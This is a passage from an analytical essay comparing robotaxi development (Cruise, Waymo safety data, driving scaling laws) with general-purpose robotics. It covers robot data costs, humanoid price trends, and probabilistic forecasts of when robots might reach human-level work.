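Lack of money doesn't explain the delay. General Motors (GM) spent more than $10 billion on Cruise, a robotaxi company in San Francisco, before it stopped funding the service in December 2024. A year earlier, California had suspended Cruise's permits after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another car had hit. At $20 an hour, the money GM spent on Cruise would pay for more than half of the 876 million hours of recordings in Goldberg's data gap. Ford and Volkswagen closed their joint venture, Argo AI, in 2022, and Ford wrote off $2.7 billion. Uber and Lyft had already sold their self-driving divisions. Waymo kept going, and raised $5.6 billion in a single funding round in October 2024. Its parent company, Alphabet, doesn't publish what Waymo has cost in total.

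Waymo was carrying passengers in the same city when Cruise failed, so Cruise's failure doesn't show that driving needed a breakthrough nobody had made. It does show that a company's budget is a poor guide to its results. An investor who knew in 2016 that driverless taxis would work, but backed Ford, General Motors or Uber to build them, would still have lost most of the money.

### Waymo in late 2026

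By October Waymo was operating about 4,000 to 4,500 vehicles in 15 American metropolitan areas, according to *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold* (Herger, 2026). It had been in one city in 2020 and four in 2024. Each new city is a little like a new task, so the much faster pace of the later ones matters for the argument about doing one task at a time. The faster pace may partly reflect that Waymo has more money now, but it could hardly have opened 11 areas in two years if each had needed as much work as Phoenix.

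Waymo provided 250,000 paid rides a week in April 2025 and 500,000 by late March 2026. FutureSearch notes that the company was still saying "over half a million" in November. Growth has probably continued, since September was a record month in California, with 50% more rides than a year earlier. But 47.9% of the miles Waymo drove there between July and September had no passenger aboard, up from 41.1% in the previous quarter (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). Reliable driving is only one of the things that determine the cost per finished task, and nobody outside the company can say whether a Waymo ride costs less to provide than one with a human driver.

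Waymo still needs people to help its cars remotely. In February 2026, it had about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time for 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43 (Waymo, 2026). The assistants advise the cars but don't steer them. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that about half of them work in the Philippines. Waymo says in Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) that some American staff can prompt a stopped car to creep forward at 2 mph, but have never done so outside training.

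In California, remote staff helped a stopped Waymo car 161,824 times between July and September, or about once every 200 miles. Over the same miles Waymo reported 201 collisions, counting even the slightest contact, or about one for every 800 times a car stopped and got help. Much of Waymo's reliability therefore depends on the car detecting that it is stuck while it can still stop safely, rather than on never getting stuck.

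Seventeen years after the project began, Waymo is still dealing with the long tail of rare situations. It took its cars off freeways for more than two months this year. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reports that as the service spreads, the cars continue to meet situations they aren't prepared for.

### Is it safer than a person?

Waymo publishes a comparison between its cars and human drivers. By June 2026 the cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel, and had these crash rates:

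| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone seriously injured or killed | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
| Any injury reported | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |

The human figures come from police reports and mileage records for passenger vehicles in the same areas, excluding freeways. Waymo gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, since busy districts have more crashes. It also raises the human injury figure, because about a third of injury crashes are never reported to the police. Average drivers would have had about 58 serious-injury crashes over this distance, and Waymo's cars had about three.

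*Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, provides an outside check on Waymo's account of its own safety. It covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Self-driving car companies have had to report scrapes that ordinary drivers wouldn't report to the police, so the researchers read the reports and kept only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported. By that standard, Waymo had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers, and 81% fewer crashes with injuries. Its crash rate was 76% lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where Waymo had driven little.

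The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports two limits of the institute's study. Waymo's driverless cars stayed off freeways during the period, and an empty car has no passengers to injure. Empty cars also affect Waymo's injury figures, but they can't explain why there were fewer crashes of all kinds. Waymo's cars haven't driven enough miles yet to compare deaths. Americans have a little over one road death per 100 million miles, so average drivers would have had only about three over Waymo's total mileage.

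For judging human-level work, the more important limit is that the comparison uses the average driver, who is sometimes drunk, tired or looking at a phone. A better comparison would be with a competent worker, such as a sober, attentive taxi driver, but Waymo says there are no public figures good enough to make it. The gap would surely be smaller, but an 80% reduction is large enough that it would be unreasonable to deny that Waymo's cars are as safe as a competent driver on the streets where they operate. They reached that standard with a map of the area, a choice of which roads to use, and remote help.

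### More miles or new methods?

The success might seem to vindicate spending on known methods. That depends on when the methods became known. Three that Waymo's researchers now use in their work on predicting traffic did not exist when Urmson gave his talk:

- **The transformer (2017).** Google researchers invented this type of network for translation. It learns which parts of its input bear on which others, so it can link a cyclist's swerve to a car door that opened two seconds earlier.
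- **Wayformer (2022).** This model puts the road layout, the traffic lights and the recent movements of everyone nearby into a single transformer. Engineers no longer have to decide beforehand how each kind of information should be combined with the rest.
- **MotionLM (2023).** This treats traffic as a kind of conversation. It divides movement into short steps, each chosen from a fixed list, as a language model chooses its next token. It predicts several road users together, so that one car's braking can affect what the next car does.

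MotionLM's list of steps also avoids the vase problem, because the model can give left and right a 50% probability each and then pick one.

The transformer was a breakthrough for driving by the definition used here, because nobody planning Google's project in 2009 could have budgeted for it. It also came from outside the field, and the robotaxi companies didn't have to pay to invent it, which fits the argument that robotics may get its missing ideas from people working on language. Wayformer and MotionLM look more like good engineering, since by 2022 it was fairly obvious that transformers were worth trying on traffic.

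The timing is evidence against giving the new methods all the credit, however. Waymo was already driving the public around Phoenix in 2020, before it had published either Wayformer or MotionLM, though the older system worked in one sunny city with wide streets. The rapid spread to other cities came after the newer methods, but it also came after years of extra driving, mapping, testing and hiring. To separate these causes, Waymo would have to train its 2015 software on today's data and see how well it drove. It has no commercial reason to do this, so we can't tell from the public evidence how much of the progress came from more money and labour.

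### Half a million hours of driving

The effect of data quantity on one modern design is much clearer. *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025), a Waymo study, used 447,000 hours of driving, all with a human at the wheel. That is more data than any published robot scaling law was based on, and about 70 times the amount used for E2EWAM.

The model sees five seconds of traffic and predicts the next 11 seconds for eight road users. Its error is the cross-entropy loss, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the step that the road user really took. If the model raises that probability from 10% to 20%, the loss for that step falls by 0.69. Baniodeh and colleagues trained 84 models, the largest with 118 million parameters, on seven computing budgets that spanned a factor of more than 100. They found that the best loss for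 each budget followed this law:

L(C) = a × C^b + L_∞

C is the computing used in training, a and b are fitted constants, and L_∞ is a floor. Because b is negative, the first term shrinks as C grows. The formula fits much better with the floor than without it.

Baniodeh and colleagues also worked out how to divide additional computing between model size and data. The best model size grew as C^0.63 and the best number of training examples as C^0.44, where C is the amount of computing. With ten times as much computing, a company should therefore use a model about 4.3 times as large and about 2.8 times as many examples. For the same amount of computing, the best driving model was around 50 times smaller than the best language model and needed correspondingly more data. They suspect that this is partly because most driving consists of going straight, so a model has to train on many routine miles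 to see enough unusual ones. If the same is true of housework, hours of video will be a poor measure of what a robot has learned.

The floor could come from the real unpredictability of traffic, but they think it more likely comes from limited data, overlapping training examples and the simplified description of the scene that the model receives. The model gets each road user's position, speed, heading and size, but no camera images, so it may receive the same description for a pedestrian looking at a phone and one looking at the car. If the simplified description is the cause, recording more miles in the same form wouldn't lower the floor, just as more video wouldn't give a robot information about touch.

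#### Did smaller errors mean better driving?

Models trained with more computing drove better in simulation. Baniodeh and colleagues adapted the models to drive a car along a given route and tested them in 30-second scenes, in which some of the other road users reacted to the car. A scene counted as a failure if the car collided with something, or if it travelled much further or much less far than the human driver had. The number of failures fell as training computing grew, following a curve of the same form as the loss curve.

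This is stronger evidence for the link than robot researchers have had. Earlier studies of driving had often found that models with smaller prediction errors drove no better, but Baniodeh and colleagues point out that those studies compared models of different designs, whereas theirs changed only the scale, so both findings can be true. A company can probably trust prediction error as a guide to performance when it enlarges one design, but it should test the models on the job when it is choosing between designs.

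The study stresses the result's limits. The computing budgets cover too small a range to establish that failures follow a power law. The tests also took place in a simulator, and a car that drove as safely as the human but much faster or slower would count as failing. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) found a similar curve in a different simulator, but a model trained by imitation was already approaching a plateau at about 20,000 scenes, whereas Waymo's data contained nearly 60 million short segments. The early plateau therefore probably has more to do with that model and its training than with driving, but a company with only the smaller experiment to go on might have stopped collecting data far too soon.

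Baniodeh and colleagues also tested a cheap substitute for demonstrations. They trained models only on the movements of other road users that Waymo's cars had observed, then tested how well the models predicted the Waymo car's own movements. Ten observed miles were as useful for training as two to three demonstrated miles. At that rate, the four million miles that the fleet was driving each week in February would be as useful as about a million demonstrated miles. Levine hopes for this flywheel in robotics, and it seems to work in driving. However, all the observations came from Waymo's own sensors, and a car's movements are easier to observe than a hand's.

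### How far the analogy goes

The roboticists Stefanie Tellex and David Watkins, quoted in Understanding AI, say that robot learning for handling objects now "feels like it felt in 2015 in self-driving cars". They mean that demonstrations are impressive but few products have been deployed. Brooks wrote in 2024 that new technologies seldom go from a laboratory demonstration to a working product in under a decade, and self-driving cars have followed that pattern.

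Driving was harder than most physical work in that it allowed fewer failures. The cars in Waymo's dataset averaged about 12.5 mph. At that speed, human drivers' rate of 3.77 injury crashes per million miles comes to one in about 21,000 hours, or ten years of full-time work. A robot that folds boxes with 99% success fails every 20 minutes, but usually only spoils a box. Its failures are more fairly compared with the times a Waymo car needs remote help, which come about every 16 hours at the same speed. Many factory managers would welcome a robot that got stuck once every two shifts. A household or factory robot could therefore become useful at a level of reliability too low for any robotaxi, which is a good reason to expect faster progress than driving made.

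In nearly every other respect driving was easier. A car has to choose a path across a flat surface without hitting anything, whereas a robot hand has to touch objects that bend, slip and spill. Roads are built to common standards, with painted lines and rules that most people follow, but drawers differ from one kitchen to the next. Driving data was also easier to collect, because a car with sensors can record the driver's actions during normal driving. The car is in effect a teleoperated robot whose operator can feel the road. A car can also usually pull over when its software can't work out what to do. Some robots can stop safely by putting an object down, but a robot halfway through pouring hot oil can't.

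The human standard is also harder to measure. Police forces count crashes, but nobody counts how often a competent cleaner breaks a plate. Without such records, a robot company could meet the human standard and be unable to prove it, or claim to have met it when it hadn't.

The biggest problem for the claim about money is that all this spending produced cars that can do only one job. Waymo's cars can't load a suitcase, and what they learned about traffic won't help a robot fold a towel. The list of jobs in Nilsson's test may include around 550 manual ones. If only a tenth of those each needed the $10 billion that General Motors spent on Cruise without finishing, the total would be $550 billion. Supporters of general robots reply that they train one model on many tasks to avoid repeating Waymo's approach hundreds of times. Self-driving cars provide no evidence on whether this works, because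 no robotaxi company has had to teach its cars a second job.

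## Forecasting what further spending will return

A company deciding in late 2026 whether to spend more on a general robot has several scaling laws to draw on, whereas General Motors had none when it put its first billions into Cruise. The company can use one to estimate a budget, add the cost of the robots, and then allow for the chance that known methods will never be enough. These calculations show which assumptions matter most, but they can't produce a reliable date for reaching human-level work.

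### The price of halving an error

Halving the reducible part of a robot's prediction error, the part above the floor E, takes 2^(1/α) times as much data. That is about 10 times as much if α is 0.3, 32 times if it is 0.2, and 1,000 times if it is 0.1. For a company that already has D hours of data, the cost is:

extra cost = price per usable hour × D × (2^(1/α) − 1)

The price per usable hour is hard to find. *What a Robot-Hour Actually Costs*, a July 2026 article in the newsletter Inside China's Machine, works it out from public statements by AgiBot, a Chinese robot maker. AgiBot's open dataset has about a million recordings, averaging under 11 seconds each. At one busy station in its data centre, a robot recorded about 200 of these a day, or 36 minutes. The average across the building was under seven minutes per robot per day, although every robot has at least one operator. The robots probably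 spent much of the remaining time idle, under repair or waiting for scenes to be rebuilt.

One usable hour took 13 to 16 hours of an operator's time at the busy station, and 68 to 86 hours at the building's average rate. With Chinese wages and a robot that lasts three years, the newsletter estimates that a usable hour costs 740 to 890 yuan ($110 to $130) at the busy station and 3,990 to 4,800 yuan ($590 to $710) at the average rate. Buyers pay 500 to 1,000 yuan. The higher estimate may be out of date, because it covers the site's first nine months. AgiBot now advertises tens of thousands of recordings a day from 200 robots, and 20,000 a day would be 100 per robot, half the busy station's rate.

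Even the lower estimate is far above the $32 per useful hour that would result if a quarter of recorded time were useful. In the United States the labour alone would cost more. Tesla offered data collectors up to $48 an hour in 2024, according to Fortune (2024). Robotics Center's *Why Cost Transparency Matters*, a guide from a company that sells such services, puts operators' wages at $20 to $50 an hour, plus 30% to 40% for benefits and other costs. At the busy station's pace, labour would therefore cost roughly $340 to $1,100 per usable hour.

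Video of people working is much cheaper. Figure paid contributors $15 million while they uploaded over 16 million videos, or about 94 cents per video. If the average video lasted ten minutes, Figure paid less than $6 per hour of video, including any it later discarded. The equipment is cheaper too. *AoE* (2026), a study of video collection, puts the cost of equipping one person at more than $50,000 for teleoperation and $300 to $800 for a handheld gripper.

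Suppose a company has 100,000 usable hours and wants to halve its reducible error:

| Price per usable hour | α = 0.3 | α = 0.2 | α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3 (filmed chores at a Shandong wage) | $2.7 million | $9.3 million | $310 million |
| $110 (robot data at a typical Chinese selling price) | $100 million | $340 million | $11 billion |
| $650 (robot data at the building's average cost) | $590 million | $2 billion | $66 billion |

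If α is 0.1 rather than 0.3, the bill is more than 100 times larger, while the two prices for robot data differ only by a factor of six. A company should therefore measure α carefully before it negotiates the price of data. It should measure α separately for video and for robot data, since the cheaper option is no bargain if its curve is flatter or its floor higher.

With an α of 0.1, the company would need about 100 million hours. The founder of Mifeng, a data platform, happens to give the same estimate for what robot models need to become about as capable as GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT. He also runs AgiBot's data collection, so he benefits if people believe data is scarce.

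A company can't always buy the data it needs at the listed price. Figure tried buying from vendors before it built its own app, and found that they could not supply enough data of the variety and quality it wanted. Simulation might reduce the amount a company has to buy. *Here’s A $32 Million Bet That Robots Don’t Need A Billion Dollars* (Koetsier, 2026) describes Antioch, a start-up that wants companies to do most of their training in simulation and use real data mainly to correct the simulator. That would save a lot of money on tasks where simulated physics is good enough.

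Larger datasets need larger models, so computing grows faster than data. The newsletter found Chinese prices of 1.3 to 2.3 yuan (20 to 35 cents) per chip-hour, and estimates that computing adds only tens of yuan to the cost of a usable hour of data. If robots followed the pattern Waymo found for driving, however, ten times as much data would take nearly 190 times as much computing. A computing cost of 30 yuan per hour of data would rise to about 560 yuan, as much as the data itself costs. Figure's commitment of $3.5 billion for chips suggests that it expects a similar rise.

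### From a smaller error to a paid job

Further spending to reduce prediction error will pay off only if the error keeps falling along the same curve beyond the range researchers have measured, smaller errors lead to more finished tasks, and customers find those tasks worth paying for. A forecaster who is 80% confident of each condition, and treats them as independent, should be only 51% confident that the spending will pay off (0.8^3).

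Companies already extrapolate well beyond the data they have. Generalist AI used its scaling law to predict a model's error at handling clothes after training on a billion recorded movements. If these were as long as AgiBot's, they would total about 3 million hours, or 11 times what Generalist had at the time. Robots have usually succeeded more often as error fell, but whether they can do paid work also depends on speed, setup and supervision, which no published scaling law for robots covers.

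### Wright's law and the price of robots

The cost of robots is easier to forecast. Wright's law, named after an engineer who studied aircraft production in the 1930s, is the observation that the cost of a product tends to fall by a fixed percentage each time total output doubles:

cost of the nth unit = cost of the first × n^(−b)

Each doubling of cumulative production multiplies the cost by 2^(−b). If b is 0.32, the cost falls by 20% per doubling, roughly the long-run rate for solar panels. RethinkX's *How much will robots cost in the future* forecasts that robot costs will fall along a similar curve to those of solar panels and batteries.

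The Chinese company Unitree is the best test so far, because it had to publish its figures before selling shares. China Daily's *Humanoid robots enter mass market* (2026) reports that the average price of its humanoids fell from 593,000 yuan in 2023 to 260,000 in 2024 and 167,000 in the first nine months of 2025. Unitree sold five humanoids in 2023 and 410 in 2024, according to Gasgoo's *Unitree Robotics IPO Reaches Key Milestone*. By the end of 2025 its total had reached 5,632 (Xinhua's *Unitree IPO draws spotlight to China's fast-growing humanoid robot sector* (2026)). Total sales therefore doubled about ten times while the price fell 72%, or about 12% per doubling. Five robots are a poor starting point, but starting from 2024 gives a similar rate of 11%.

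However, the average cost of making a robot fell only from 73,200 yuan to 62,200, or less than 2% per doubling. Unitree charged eight times its production cost in 2023 and less than three times in 2025, and it also started selling smaller models. Most of the fall in price therefore came from thinner margins and a different mix of products, and margins can't shrink forever. If the price kept falling by 12% per doubling, it would drop below the 2025 production cost after about eight more doublings.

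The market research firm IDC forecasts that companies will ship more than 510,000 humanoids in 2030, according to Xinhua's *China's Unitree launches IPO process amid humanoid robotics boom* (2026). If shipments grew steadily to that level, the total number of humanoids ever made would double between five and six times after 2025. Prices would roughly halve if they fell 12% with each doubling, and would fall by about 70% at the solar rate. Production costs would fall by only about 10% at Unitree's rate.

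A single rate for the whole robot can also mislead. *China's price war cuts humanoid robot hand costs in half* (Liao, 2026) reports that high-precision parts have resisted the price cuts. The investment bank William Blair estimates that motors and joints make up over half the cost of building a humanoid. If those parts never got cheaper, the robot would always cost more than half of what it costs now, however cheap the hands became. A careful forecast would use a separate rate for each part.

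Price may soon stop being the main obstacle. By one Chinese estimate, a humanoid is worth buying at 160,000 yuan if it replaces a whole worker, or 80,000 if it is half as productive. China Daily reports that one industrial model, Astribot's T1, already starts at 89,900 yuan. EngineAI, another Chinese manufacturer, says a general-purpose humanoid able to do practical tasks now costs less than 100,000 yuan (TechNode, *ENGINEAI says general-purpose humanoid robot costs have fallen below RMB100,000*, 2026). But advanced industrial humanoids can still cost more than $250,000, and Robotics & Automation News (2026) rightly warns that low prices won't help if the robots can't work reliably.

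William Blair expects that humanoids could cost less than $10 an hour to run by the early 2030s. At $10 an hour, a robot that works at a third of a person's speed takes three hours, and $30, to do what a person does in one hour. Doubling its speed would save $15, while halving the price of its body would save less, because the body is only part of the hourly cost. Much of the remaining saving therefore depends on whether known methods can produce better software.

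### Allowing for a missing breakthrough

A forecast can include both possibilities. Let p be the chance that known methods are enough, and F(T) the chance that, if they are, developers reach human-level work within T years. If a breakthrough is necessary, let h be its hazard rate. Then:

chance of success within T years = p × F(T) + (1 − p) × (1 − e^(−hT))

This version assumes that developers can use the breakthrough as soon as they find it. If p is 0.4 and F(10) is 0.8, the chance of success within ten years is about 70% when h is 0.1 and about 48% when h is 0.03. These inputs are illustrative, and nobody has measured them.

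In practice, developers would need time to collect new data, build factories and test robots. If this took five years, only breakthroughs in the first five years would count, so T in the second half of the formula would become T − 5. The 70% would fall to 56%, and the 48% to 40%. Getting from the transformer to ChatGPT took about five years, and hardware could easily take longer.

The formula also assumes that only one breakthrough is missing. If robots needed two, and researchers could start looking for the second only after finding the first, a hazard rate of 0.1 for each would give a probability of 48% instead of 70%.

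People argue mostly about p, but its importance depends on h. If h is 0.1, raising p from 0.1 to 0.9 increases the ten-year chance only from 65% to 78%. If h is 0.03, the same change increases it from 31% to 75%. Someone who expects breakthroughs to come quickly therefore has little reason to care whether robots need one.

A forecaster should also lower p after repeated failure. If h was 0.03 and ten years passed without success, a starting p of 0.4 should fall to about 0.15, because known methods would have had time to work.

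### Estimating a hazard rate from past effort

It is hard to estimate a hazard rate for something that has never happened. Davidson (2021) tried to do this for artificial general intelligence in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, defining it as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well and as cheaply as a person. Davidson deliberately ignored how AI works and started from how long people have tried and failed, and how long comparable projects have taken.

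The simplest way to make this forecast is Laplace's rule of succession. After n failures and no successes, the rule puts the chance of success on the next attempt at 1/(n + 2). AI research began in 1956, so by 2020 there had been 64 years of failure, which made the chance of success 1 in 66 for the next year and 20% by 2036. But in 1956 the same rule would have given researchers an absurd 50% chance of success in their first year and 91% in their first ten.

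Davidson therefore replaced the initial 50% with a much lower figure, 1/N:

chance that the next attempt succeeds = 1 / (N + n/v)

Here v sets how quickly failures lower the estimate, and Davidson usually sets it to 1. If N is 100, the chance starts at 1% and falls to 0.5% after 100 failures. Davidson's central value for N is 300, which gives about a 4% chance of general intelligence by 2036.

Davidson also counted every 1% increase in the total research effort so far, rather than each year, as one attempt, so that a fast-growing field makes more attempts per year. This raised the estimate to 8%. Counting increases in the computing used for the largest AI system raised it to 15%. Davidson's overall estimate was 8%, with a plausible range from 1% to 18%.

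The method can be applied roughly to robots. Brooks and his students were working on a humanoid called Cog by 1993, Deccan Herald reports. If people have been looking for the missing idea since then, they have failed for 33 years. With an N of 100, the chance of finding it in the next ten years is about 7%. The chance is higher if total research effort grows tenfold in those ten years. Davidson took 4.3% a year as normal growth for a research field, and at that rate a tenfold increase would take 55 years. Counting the ten years as 55 normal years of attempts raises the chance to about 29%, equivalent to an h of about 0.035. With Davidson's central N of 300, the two chances are about 3% and 14%. By this method, an h of 0.03 is fairly optimistic, and 0.1 is very optimistic.

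Critics have good reasons to distrust such numbers. The estimates depend most on N, which Davidson chose by comparing AI with other ambitious technologies, using arguments he calls fairly weak. A reader of *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, an explanation of the method by a writer at Epoch AI, objected that research has no clear "first trial" whose chance of success anyone could estimate. Some academic reviewers of Davidson's report thought its figures were too precise.

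The most serious objection to the method is that it ignores how close researchers are to the goal. Davidson listed this as a weakness and expected it to make estimates for the next few years too high. But progress so far makes the estimate of 8% by 2036 look much too low, since AI was solving open mathematics problems within five years. A forecaster who ignored robots' recent progress could make the same mistake. Epoch AI rated Davidson's model the best of those that rely on past track records, but noted that such models gave later dates than models based on how AI develops. The method is a reasonable starting point if the forecaster then adjusts for what robots can do.

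### What extra money changes

Extra money raises F when known methods work and developers are short of something they can buy, such as usable recordings or computing. It raises h when it pays for more attempts at new ideas, although doubling a research budget will probably less than double h, because ideas tend to get more expensive. Which is the better use of money depends on p. Suppose that the same sum could either raise F(10) from 0.8 to 0.95 or double h from 0.03 to 0.06:

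| Chance of success within ten years | p = 0.4 | p = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| No extra money | 48% | 69% |
| Spend it on known methods | 54% | 81% |
| Spend it on research | 59% | 73% |

Further spending can be justified whether or not known methods are enough. People who doubt that they are should fund research, while people who trust them should buy data.

Some of the money going into robotics does little to improve robots. Leju, a Chinese robot maker, earned 45% of the revenue from its main humanoid in 2025 from customers who wanted it for data collection, according to the Inside China's Machine article. Its prospectus lists municipal development companies and a state research institute among these customers. If their robots sit idle as often as AgiBot's appear to have, the spending will yield little data. When Unitree sold shares in August, investors in one part of the offering bid for about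 2,760 times as many as were initially available. Such demand may raise the share price without improving the robots.

Spending can even lower h. Brooks told Deccan Herald that he mainly worries the rush into fashionable training methods will leave other promising ideas neglected. If a company pays researchers large salaries to collect and process video, some of them might otherwise have found the missing idea.

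### Spending in stages

A company that is unsure whether known methods are enough should avoid committing all its money at once. Suppose a robot programme costs $10 billion. There is a 40% chance that known methods are enough, in which case the programme would earn $20 billion. Otherwise it would earn nothing. Paying for everything now loses $2 billion on average (0.4 × 20 − 10).

Now suppose the company first spends $1 billion of the total on a test. If known methods are enough, the robot passes 80% of the time, and if they aren't, it passes 20% of the time. The company spends the other $9 billion only after a pass. It now gains about $1.4 billion on average:

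0.4 × 0.8 × (20 − 9) − 0.6 × 0.2 × 9 − 1 = 1.44

The test makes the programme worth starting, although it is often wrong. It does so because the company can stop.

That only works if the company would stop. After a disappointing result, someone can always argue that the robot needed more data or that the test was unfair. So before each stage the company should register two things with people who don't work on the project: a prediction, and the result that would end the spending. The prediction should be about the tasks the robot finishes rather than its next-action error.

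Each stage must also be large enough to show how quickly failures fall as data grows. Figure's robot failed at 44% of its chores in unfamiliar homes. Suppose its failure rate falls in proportion to D^(−α), where D is the amount of data, with no floor. After one doubling of the data, it would fail 36% of the time if α is 0.3 and 41% if α is 0.1. With 420 attempts, chance alone could move the result by almost five percentage points, so the test would barely separate the two. After three doublings, the rates would be 24% and 36%, which the same test could easily tell apart.

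Figure has already staged its spending to some extent, testing its data app in secret for four months before committing over $1 billion to data and computing. But it has not said publicly what result would make it stop. Some spending is also hard to split into stages, since companies often have to order chips long before they arrive. Waiting for results can also let a rival get ahead. Staging is most useful when p is uncertain and a test is cheap compared with the full programme, which is roughly the situation robot companies are in now.

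### Forecasts with dates

Forecasters disagree widely about robots, partly because they are predicting different things:

| Forecaster | Forecast |
|---|---|
| IDC | More than 510,000 humanoids shipped in 2030 |
| William Blair | Humanoids could cost under $10 an hour to run by the early 2030s |
| Benjie Holson | Home robots no sooner than about 2032 |
| Ken Goldberg | No humanoid surgeons or butlers by 2035 |
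| Rodney Brooks | Today's humanoids gone and mostly forgotten by about 2040 |

None of these forecasts covers human-level work across many jobs. They could all come true, since companies might sell half a million cheap humanoids in 2030 and the owners might discard them by 2040. Only Holson and Goldberg address what robots will be able to do, and both mostly give the earliest date they would expect rather than the most likely one.

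Elon Musk's forecast is more optimistic, but it has no deadline, so nobody can show that it was wrong. In October 2025 Musk said that Tesla's humanoid could probably be five times as productive as a person because it can work around the clock. A week has 168 hours, 4.2 times a 40-hour working week, so a robot that never stopped would still have to work about 20% faster than a person to be five times as productive. Robots were typically three to ten times slower than people when Epoch AI reviewed them this year.

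Forecasts of sales are easier to check. The data firm GGII expected China to produce 100,000 to 200,000 humanoids in 2026, according to China Daily. *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (Koetsier, 2026) reports IDC's count of nearly 25,000 shipped worldwide in the first half of the year. *Humanoid robot shipments top 22,000 in 1H26 as industrial use gains ground* (Yu, 2026) gives a slightly lower total. China would need to make about three times as many in the second half as in the first to reach even 100,000. GGII's forecast was probably too optimistic, even though shipments more than quintupled.

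Older predictions about whole jobs have usually been too optimistic as well. Herbert Simon predicted that machines would be able to do any human work within twenty years, a period that ended in 1985. Most robotaxi forecasts from the 2010s were wrong. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton predicted that machine learning would make radiologists obsolete within five years, but they are still at work, according to Deccan Herald.

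Predictions about single tasks, by contrast, have often been too pessimistic. Robots completed most of the first Humanoid Olympics well ahead of Holson's timetable, and within nine months one could sometimes do Goldberg's light bulb task. These are only a few famous cases, but they suggest that forecasters should expect new demonstrations to come sooner than sceptics predict, and robots that do whole jobs for pay to come later than their makers promise.
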